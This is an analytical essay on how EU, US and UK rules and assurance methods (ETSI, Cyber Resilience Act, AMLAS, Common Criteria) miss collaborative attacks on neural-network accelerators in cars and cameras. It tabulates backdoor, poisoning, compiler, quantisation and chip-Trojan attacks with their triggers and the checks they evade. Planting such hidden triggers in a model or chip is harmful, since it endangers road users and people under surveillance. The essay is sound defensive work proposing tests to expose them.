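Clause 11.8 comes closest to a test of both hardware and software. A red team, which attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses, can follow an attack from one part of the system to another, unlike a fixed list of tests. The term "composite" in the clause suggests testing several attacks together. The committee deserves credit for including the subject, since the safety standards for cars list no comparable heading in their contents.

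The clause is short, though. The contents list puts it on the same page as the sections before and after it and the start of the next clause, so it fills less than a page, while the measures against model poisoning run to about three. The heading also doesn't specify what a composite test must combine. Poisoned data and an adversarial image would make a composite attack without involving the chip.

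A red team would also need the hardware, because it couldn't find the circuit from the model file alone. With a finished camera, it could carry out a reference execution, but this would reveal the attack only if one of the pictures contained the cap's pattern or something very close to it. None of the headings requires a test on the camera's own chip, so a manufacturer and an assessor could interpret clause 11.8 very differently.

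### ETSI's broader standard

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has published an AI security standard, EN 304 223, with 13 principles for designing, developing, deploying, maintaining and retiring AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026), the standard covers systems that use deep neural networks and combines established security practices with measures for AI-specific risks.

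The standard is broader than prEN 18282 in this respect. A company that follows the standard has no reason to exclude the chip as conventional infrastructure. The standard addresses integrators and operators as well as vendors. This helps because the integrator may be the first company to have both the model and the chip, and the operator may be the first to see the camera fail.

The standard builds on a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. That code has separate principles for infrastructure, the supply chain and testing, all of which would be relevant to the tampered camera. But a company could secure its servers, vet its suppliers and test its model without comparing the model's answers with those of the finished product.

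News reports on the standard mention threats such as poisoned data and hidden instructions in text, but not altered accelerators. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* describes the next planned guidance, which covers generative AI and problems such as deepfakes. When techUK wrote about the standard, ETSI was still developing the document on how to assess compliance. That document would be a good place to specify which hardware testers must use.

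### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products and takes full effect in December 2027 (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). It applies to the whole camera and to many components that companies sell separately, which can include chips, so it is the most obvious EU law for the part of the attack that involves the chip.

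Manufacturers have to assess a product's security risks and take care that components they buy from others don't undermine its security. They also have to deal with weaknesses found after the sale. If researchers discovered a Trojan in an accelerator, the camera maker would have to respond even though another company supplied the chip. An update might at least stop the camera from using the accelerator.

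The Act is less effective while the Trojan is hidden. It requires products to be free of *known* exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale, and a successful attacker keeps the camera maker from knowing about the Trojan. The duty of care over components may lead the maker to ask the supplier more questions, but a dishonest supplier can answer falsely.

Detailed standards are only starting to appear. ETSI has put 17 product-specific drafts through an approval process, and the first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act came out on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*).

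If a high-risk AI system meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, it also counts as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. This spares companies from proving the same thing twice. The wording of the declaration matters, though, because one that covers secure updates and access controls doesn't show that the model produces correct outputs on the chip.

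A camera maker could therefore combine its AI team's tests of the model under prEN 18282 with its product security team's assessment of the chip under the Cyber Resilience Act. But nobody had run the tests and the assessment together with the cap in view.

### American and British limits on Chinese cameras

The United States and Britain also have rules based on who made the equipment. In the US, section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying surveillance equipment from the Chinese makers Hikvision and Dahua for purposes such as guarding government buildings. Since August 2020, it has also restricted federal contracts with companies that use such equipment. The section doesn't generally stop a private shop from using a camera it already owns.

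In November 2022, the US communications regulator, the FCC, stopped approving new equipment from the two companies unless they could show that it wouldn't be sold for such uses. A court largely upheld the restrictions in 2024 but told the FCC to reconsider its broad definition of critical infrastructure. In October 2025, the FCC voted to extend the restrictions to devices containing certain components from listed companies.

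In the same month as the FCC's first decision, the British government told its departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the maker was subject to China's National Intelligence Law. That law can require companies to help China's intelligence services. The instruction was not a general ban on sales.

None of these measures had an expiry date when the authorities adopted them. Their exceptions and lists of companies can change, so a buyer needs to check the current versions before signing a contract.

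Section 889 can reach further into a product than the US rule on connected cars. It also covers systems in which equipment from a listed company is a substantial or essential component. Huawei is on the list, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs camera chips, so a camera from an unlisted brand could fall under the ban because of its processor. To find out, the buyer needs to know who made the chip.

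The British instruction restricts cameras by site as well as by maker. A camera that a ministry may not install at its entrance could still be installed on a shopping street, where it might record far more faces. Neither country's rules would block a tampered accelerator from an unlisted company or an altered model downloaded from a public website.

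## What an assurance standard would need to require

To close the gap between the rules for models and the rules for chips, an assurance standard would have to address the eight attacks in this table. The "picture counter" is the Trojan that Ahmed and colleagues put into circuits built with FINN, and the "dormant Trojan" is Warnecke and colleagues' attack on a traffic-sign recogniser.

| Attack | Who must be dishonest or compromised | When they act | What triggers the effect | Inspection that passes | Check that could reveal it |
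|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu-Fu | A supplier of both the chip and the toolchain | Before delivery | A signal to the chip | Accuracy test | Reference execution while the signal is on |
| Picture counter | The toolchain supplier | When the toolchain builds the circuit | A set number of pictures | The toolchain's own check | A long replay without resets |
| Dormant Trojan | Someone in the chip's supply chain and someone with access to the car | During design or manufacture, and again after delivery | A patch on a sign | Signature check on the model | Comparing answers in service |
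| HAMLOCK | The chip manufacturer, which may also alter the model | Before delivery | A small pattern in the picture | Scan of the model, or test of the chip with a trusted model | Reference execution on pictures with the pattern |
| VillainNet | The model provider | During training | A pattern, while the car uses a particular subnetwork | Tests of other subnetworks | Testing every permitted subnetwork on altered pictures |
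| Compiler backdoor | The model provider | Before compilation | A pattern, but only after compilation | Scan of the uncompiled model | Comparing the compiled and uncompiled models on altered pictures |
| QuRA | The supplier of the rounding tool | During conversion | A pattern | Inspection of the original model | Rounding the original weights again with an independent tool |
| GPUThor | Nobody in the supply chain, but the attacker must run a program on the device | In service | The attacker's program | Signature check at start-up | Checksums and memory-error counts in service |

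An accuracy test on ordinary pictures before delivery could miss all eight attacks. Most also need fewer accomplices than the term "collaborative" suggests, and only the dormant Trojan requires access on two occasions. A standard that covered only conspiracies between suppliers would therefore miss most of the attacks in the table.

For an assessor, the most important difference between these attacks is whether the original model still gives the right answer. If it does, as with HAMLOCK, running it on a trusted computer and comparing the outputs can expose the altered system. The comparison doesn't expose VillainNet, because the whole fault is in the model and the trusted computer gives the same wrong answer as the car. It works for the compiler backdoor only if the trusted computer runs the uncompiled model.

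### Eight requirements

Each requirement below addresses at least one attack in the first table. The costs are rough estimates for one car model with one sign recogniser, assuming the manufacturer already has test equipment.

| Requirement | Attack it answers | Who can produce the evidence | Rough cost | Does an existing rule ask for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the model, toolchain and chip together, as deployed | HAMLOCK | Car maker | 3 engineer-months | Partly, in ISO/PAS 8800 and UN Regulation 155 |
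| Record the origin of each part | QuRA | Every supplier, with checks by the car maker | 2 engineer-months | Partly, in Regulation 155 |
| Show that the system matches a reference execution | Compiler backdoor | Car maker or independent laboratory | 4 engineer-months | No |
| Analyse deliberate faults as well as random ones | Hu-Fu | Safety and security teams | 2 engineer-months | Yes, but in separate standards |
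| Compare answers in service and define a safe response | Dormant Trojan | Car maker and a second chip supplier | Another chip in every car | No |
| Control field updates | Dormant Trojan | Car maker and workshops | 1 engineer-month, then a few days per update | Mostly |
| Keep logs that can tell sabotage from malfunction | GPUThor | Car maker | 2 engineer-months, plus storage | Partly, in Regulation 155 |
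| State the remaining risk | VillainNet | Car maker, with review by the assessor | 1 engineer-month | Partly, in ISO/PAS 8800 |

To assess the parts together, engineers test the exact model file, toolchain version and chip revision that will go into the car, in every permitted configuration. Computing time is a small part of the effort. With 32 configurations and 10,000 pictures, the tests take about three hours at 30 pictures a second. Adding 100 altered copies of every picture would take another 12 days. The assessor should ask for the model's output for each picture as well as its overall accuracy, and for the list of patches and patterns the engineers tried. ISO's AI specification has headings on integrating the AI system and on physical testing, so an assessor could ask for this work under it.

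An assessor needs a signed record of origin that lists who supplied the training data, the model, each tool, each licensed circuit block and the finished silicon. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), a British code of practice on how security affects vehicle safety, reproduces a government principle that companies should be able to check the origin of all their supplies. The record shows which companies could reach more than one part, and it lets the manufacturer find the affected cars if one of those companies is later found to be compromised, but it doesn't reveal tampering.

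A reference execution should run the original model on hardware from a different supplier and use none of the car's conversion tools. The car maker or a laboratory can do this without seeing the circuit design. The evidence is a file of every frame on which the reference and the car's system differed, with an explanation of each difference. Accuracy figures can't replace this file, because two systems that each read 95% of frames correctly can disagree on as many as 10%.

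To analyse deliberate faults, the developer starts with the most dangerous wrong answers and works out who could cause them. BSI suggests useful questions, such as whether a weakness that is harmless in one component could help someone exploit another. HAMLOCK's altered model is almost exactly this kind of weakness. The assessor should also see a second review of every combination of faults that the safety team dismissed as too unlikely. BSI's example is a car that accelerates by itself just as its brakes fail. BSI also points out that an attacker could distract the driver through the entertainment system, so a hazard that engineers rated as easy to control may be harder to control during an attack.

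### Evidence from cars on the road

Evidence that comparing two accelerators in service works should come from trials in which one has been deliberately altered. Engineers could load wrong weights into one accelerator, drive towards patched signs on a test track, and measure how soon the car reacts. Comparison in service is the most expensive requirement. If the second chip cost $40, fitting it to 500,000 cars would cost $20 million before any extra wiring or cooling. For a station camera, officers' checks of each match can partly replace the comparison, but they don't reveal missed matches.

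The safe response also needs testing. Guidance from the University of York gives the example of false data that makes an autonomous vehicle brake in the centre of a junction, so an assessor should ask where the car will stop as well as how quickly.

After each change to the model, toolchain, chip configuration or control unit, the manufacturer should repeat the reference execution and record both the change and the results. Regulation 156, the companion to Regulation 155, requires manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects safety. Neither regulation clearly requires a new comparison when only the compiler has changed. A workshop that replaces a control unit should also have to confirm that the manufacturer has tested the new chip's revision with the current model.

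Regulation 155 requires vehicles to support forensic analysis of attacks, but it doesn't specify what a neural network's log should contain. A useful log would include the image, the class scores from both accelerators, the software versions, the number of images since start-up and the count of corrected memory errors. Investigators could then compare the likely causes.

| What investigators find | Likely cause |
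|---|---|
| Both accelerators and the reference give the same wrong answer | A gap in training, or a backdoor in the model |
| One accelerator fails repeatedly, but only on pictures with a particular detail | A Trojan or a toolchain fault |
| One accelerator fails on many kinds of picture until the car reloads its weights | A random memory fault |
| The same failures follow a sharp rise in corrected memory errors | Deliberate bit flips, or failing memory |

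None of these findings proves intent, because an accidental toolchain bug can look like a Trojan. Investigators would also need the record of origin to see who introduced the faulty part. The storage needed is manageable. A high-definition colour frame contains about 6.2 million values, so 30 uncompressed frames take up about 187 megabytes, or 68 gigabytes a year if that many are saved once a day. Compression would reduce this, but it would have to be lossless, because lossy compression might alter a pattern only a few pixels wide.

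The statement of remaining risk should list the attacks that the tests could not rule out, the suppliers the manufacturer has assumed are honest, and the conditions that would reopen the assessment. "No backdoor found" isn't enough; for a model with selectable subnetworks, a better statement would be that the manufacturer tested eight subnetworks, blocked the rest, and cannot rule out a trigger unlike the patterns it tried.

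### Joint arguments for safety and security

Several of these requirements need safety and security engineers to work from the same facts. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) wrote that keeping the two disciplines separate was becoming untenable, and proposed starting from a structured safety case and working out how security affects it. Since then, the difficulty has been finding a method that engineers will use.

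*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) reviews earlier attempts to assure safety and security together. One extends STPA to cover security, but a case study in the car industry found this extension most useful in the concept phase and insufficient by itself. Joint workshops let the safety and security teams work directly together, but they take a lot of time and depend on everyone being competent in both subjects. Diagrams that combine random faults with attacks show how the two can lead to the same accident, but they handle dependence between events poorly, which is a serious weakness for analysing collaborative attacks.

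Johnson and Kelly argue against merging safety and security into one process, because security teams are usually smaller and can't attend every safety meeting, and because several major security patches may appear before one full analysis is finished. They propose writing separate safety and security arguments with the same basic structure, and setting points in the project at which the teams must exchange information.

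This looks like the best basis for a standard, if the standard specifies the exchange points. For a sign recogniser, these could be the choice of accelerator, the first compiled model and every later update. Johnson and Kelly's principles require engineers to define and meet security requirements for software and to deal with weaknesses that the software introduces, but they don't cover circuits. A standard would also need to add matching principles for the chip, and one for faults that appear only when the software runs on it.

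Practical experience of combining safety and security assurance is limited. Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, applied the framework to a general functional-safety standard and to Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating security products. *Security Informed Safety* (2025), from SCSC, a British club for safety engineers, turns the framework into guidance and notes that little advice existed on how to structure a joint argument. A British government *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) reports that there had been no worked examples of combining safety and human-factors data with its approach to secure design. The thesis *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) develops a way to build security arguments for cars and examines how companies can manage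 the evidence.

### AMLAS and the missing attacker

AMLAS is a method for building a safety argument for a machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six stages, covering scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. It also provides argument templates that engineers can fill in with the details of their project.

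In the worked example, a stop-sign detector must find the sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The engineers test these requirements in rain, fog and glare, and with damaged or partly hidden signs. When a toolchain rounds the weights for the car's computer, the engineers repeat the verification tests on that computer.

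The repeated tests bring AMLAS close to what is needed against a collaborative attack. But the engineers check whether the rounded model still meets its targets, not whether it gives the same answer as the original on each picture. Suppose the detector, running on an altered chip, reads 97% of ordinary frames correctly but misreads 78% of frames with a patched sign. If one test frame in 40 showed such a sign, the detector would still read about 95.1% of all test frames correctly and pass.

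*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), an earlier version, mentions adversarial behaviour as one source of bad inputs to the model. It tells engineers to predict the model's wrong outputs and design the car to cope with them, but the engineers base these predictions on tests that a model with a dormant Trojan would pass. Its advice on hardware includes checking whether the chip has enough computing power for the model.

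None of the six stages in AMLAS is devoted to deliberate attackers, but the deployment stage is an obvious place to address them. In that stage, engineers log their assumptions about the hardware and software, then check them. They could add that the chip contains no circuits outside its approved design, or that the toolchain supplier is honest. An assessor could then ask for evidence supporting assumptions that nobody had previously written down.

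Other guidance on AI security doesn't fill the gap. *Principles for the security of machine learning*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), offers context for decisions and isn't meant as a full assurance framework. *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”* (Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, 2025) matches uses of AI in cars with possible attacks. For traffic-sign recognition, its table lists only adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

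### An argument for a traffic-sign recogniser

The following argument adds an attacker to Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign requirements. Its top claim is that, at speeds up to 50 km/h, the recogniser reads stop signs well enough for the car to stop safely, even if one supplier has tampered with the part it supplies.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Strength with present methods |
|---|---|---|
| A. On a trusted computer, the original model meets the stop-sign requirements | Tests on pictures kept out of training, in varied weather and light | Good |
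| B. The original model contains no planted behaviour | Record of origin, model scans, tests on altered pictures | Weak |
| C. On the tested pictures, the car's chip gives the same answers as the original model | Reference execution in every permitted configuration | Good |
| D. The chip also gives the same answers on pictures that nobody has tested | No sufficient evidence | **Not supported** |
| E. If the chip gives a different answer, the car notices and responds safely | Second accelerator, trials with an altered chip | Fair, if the accelerators are independent |
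| F. The other claims stay true after updates and repairs | Repeated tests, update records, logs | Good, if every change triggers a new test |

Present methods cannot support Claim D. A high-definition frame has 6.2 million values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible pictures has about 15 million digits. Mathematical proofs can cover small changes to a chosen picture, but Paterson and colleagues write that these techniques don't yet scale to many of the networks used in industry. Such a proof would also cover only the model, not the hardware that runs it.

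The top claim can still hold without D if the evidence for E is strong enough. At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second, and comfortable braking, at 3 metres per second squared, takes 32 metres. If the car first detects the sign at 80 metres, it has 48 metres to decide, or about 100 frames at 30 frames a second. Waiting for five frames of disagreement before reacting uses only 2.3 metres of that. At 80 km/h, braking alone would take 82 metres, so the manufacturer would have to require detection from further away before extending the claim to faster roads.

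But Claim E doesn't help with B, because both accelerators run the same model. The manufacturer can add an independent check, such as a map of stop signs or a second model from another provider. Otherwise it has to narrow the top claim to tampering with the chip or toolchain, and list a dishonest model provider among the remaining risks. An assessor should accept the narrower claim more readily than a broad one supported only by clean scan results.

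### Common Criteria and other hardware reviews

Common Criteria could supply some of the evidence about the chip. It is published as the ISO/IEC 15408 series, and the latest edition of Part 1 is ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). According to an ISO/IEC draft, the series gives laboratories common requirements so that buyers can compare independent evaluations of hardware, firmware (software built into a device) or other software. A manufacturer states which security functions its product provides, and a laboratory checks them. The seven assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thorough the evaluation is, not how secure the product is.

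From EAL4 upwards, the developer must show the laboratory how it implemented the security functions, which for a chip can include the circuit description. This would help the laboratory find a Trojan in the design, but not one that a foundry adds. The larger problem is that the laboratory evaluates the chip only against the manufacturer's claims. For a security chip, the manufacturer typically claims that it protects keys and checks software. A circuit that adds 10 to a class score contradicts neither claim, so a laboratory could correctly certify an accelerator without looking for such a circuit.

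A protection profile, which lists requirements for a type of product, could solve this by making correct arithmetic a security function. DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025), written by companies, laboratories and government bodies, covers specialised security hardware, but no equivalent for neural accelerators appears to exist. Without one, international recognition would be limited, because participating countries recognise evaluations up to level 4 under a collaborative profile but only up to level 2 otherwise (Common Criteria, *Certified Products*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, drafted the EU's own scheme based on Common Criteria.

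Companies have started to get reviews of chips that run neural networks. PSA Certified's *STM32N65x Arm®‑based 32-bit MCU* (2025) records a Level 3 certificate for a small processor with a neural accelerator for pictures and sound. The manufacturer, STMicroelectronics, also published *STM32N6xx security guidance for SESIP level 3 certification* (2025), for a related scheme that covers connected devices. PSA Certified evaluations concentrate on the root of trust, the protected part that holds keys and checks software at start-up, so the certificate is not proof that a laboratory examined the accelerator's arithmetic.

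For data centres, the Open Compute Project, an industry group, runs a review programme called S.A.F.E. The reviews cover firmware and do not give products a pass or fail, according to NCC Group, which carries them out. Microsoft reports that AMD was among the first companies to trial publishing a short audit under the programme, for its MI300X AI processors. A newer set of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., would let reviewers confirm that a product meets a specification, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

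IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) offers a deeper review of resistance to physical attack, which ideally includes the chip's design code. Its examples of parts that may need this review include the root of trust and encryption circuits, but not the circuits that run neural networks. Adding those circuits would require only a modest change to the written scope but a lot more review work, since they can take up much of an AI chip.

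### The case against new requirements

Manufacturers already produce a great deal of safety evidence. AMLAS alone results in 34 pieces of evidence for one component, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to emergency braking for pedestrians. More requirements could take engineers away from work on faults that injure people now, and small companies would find them hardest to afford.

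This objection is stronger for some requirements than for others. Excluding the second accelerator, the estimates in the requirements table total 15 engineer-months, or $225,000 at an assumed $15,000 a month. Over a production run of 500,000 cars, that is 45 cents a car. Even if the true figure is ten times higher, it would be $4.50 a car, compared with $40 for a second chip. A standard could therefore require the cheaper evidence for every network that affects safety, and require comparison in service only where a wrong answer could kill someone and no map, other sensor or attentive driver would prevent it. A specialist car maker that sells 500 cars a year would still pay far more per car, unless its suppliers shared the tests of a common chip and model.

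Chip designers have good reasons to keep their circuits secret. A competitor could copy a leaked design, and Johnson and Kelly warn that a published safety argument can give attackers a blueprint of a system's weaknesses. But an assessor doesn't have to publish what a supplier discloses. Under S.A.F.E., the supplier gets a confidential full report and the public gets a short signed one. Reference execution and comparison in service don't require the design. Secrecy is a stronger objection to a compulsory design review, especially if a foreign government's laboratory would carry it out.

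The lack of known incidents is the most persuasive objection. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real attacks on machine learning and concluded that defenders could often handle them with ordinary security measures. Its survey found no real case of poisoning by an attacker with partial or no knowledge of the model. By this reasoning, a manufacturer should sign its files, restrict access and fix known weaknesses before paying for exotic tests.

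Most of that advice is compatible with the requirements, since records of origin and controlled updates are ordinary security measures. The paper also makes an exception for models that companies give to users, because a determined attacker can extract their details. Every car and camera with its own accelerator fits that exception. The paper's evidence weakens the case for making every manufacturer buy a second accelerator immediately. It is a much weaker argument against keeping the logs, because the statistics leave out attacks that nobody recognises.
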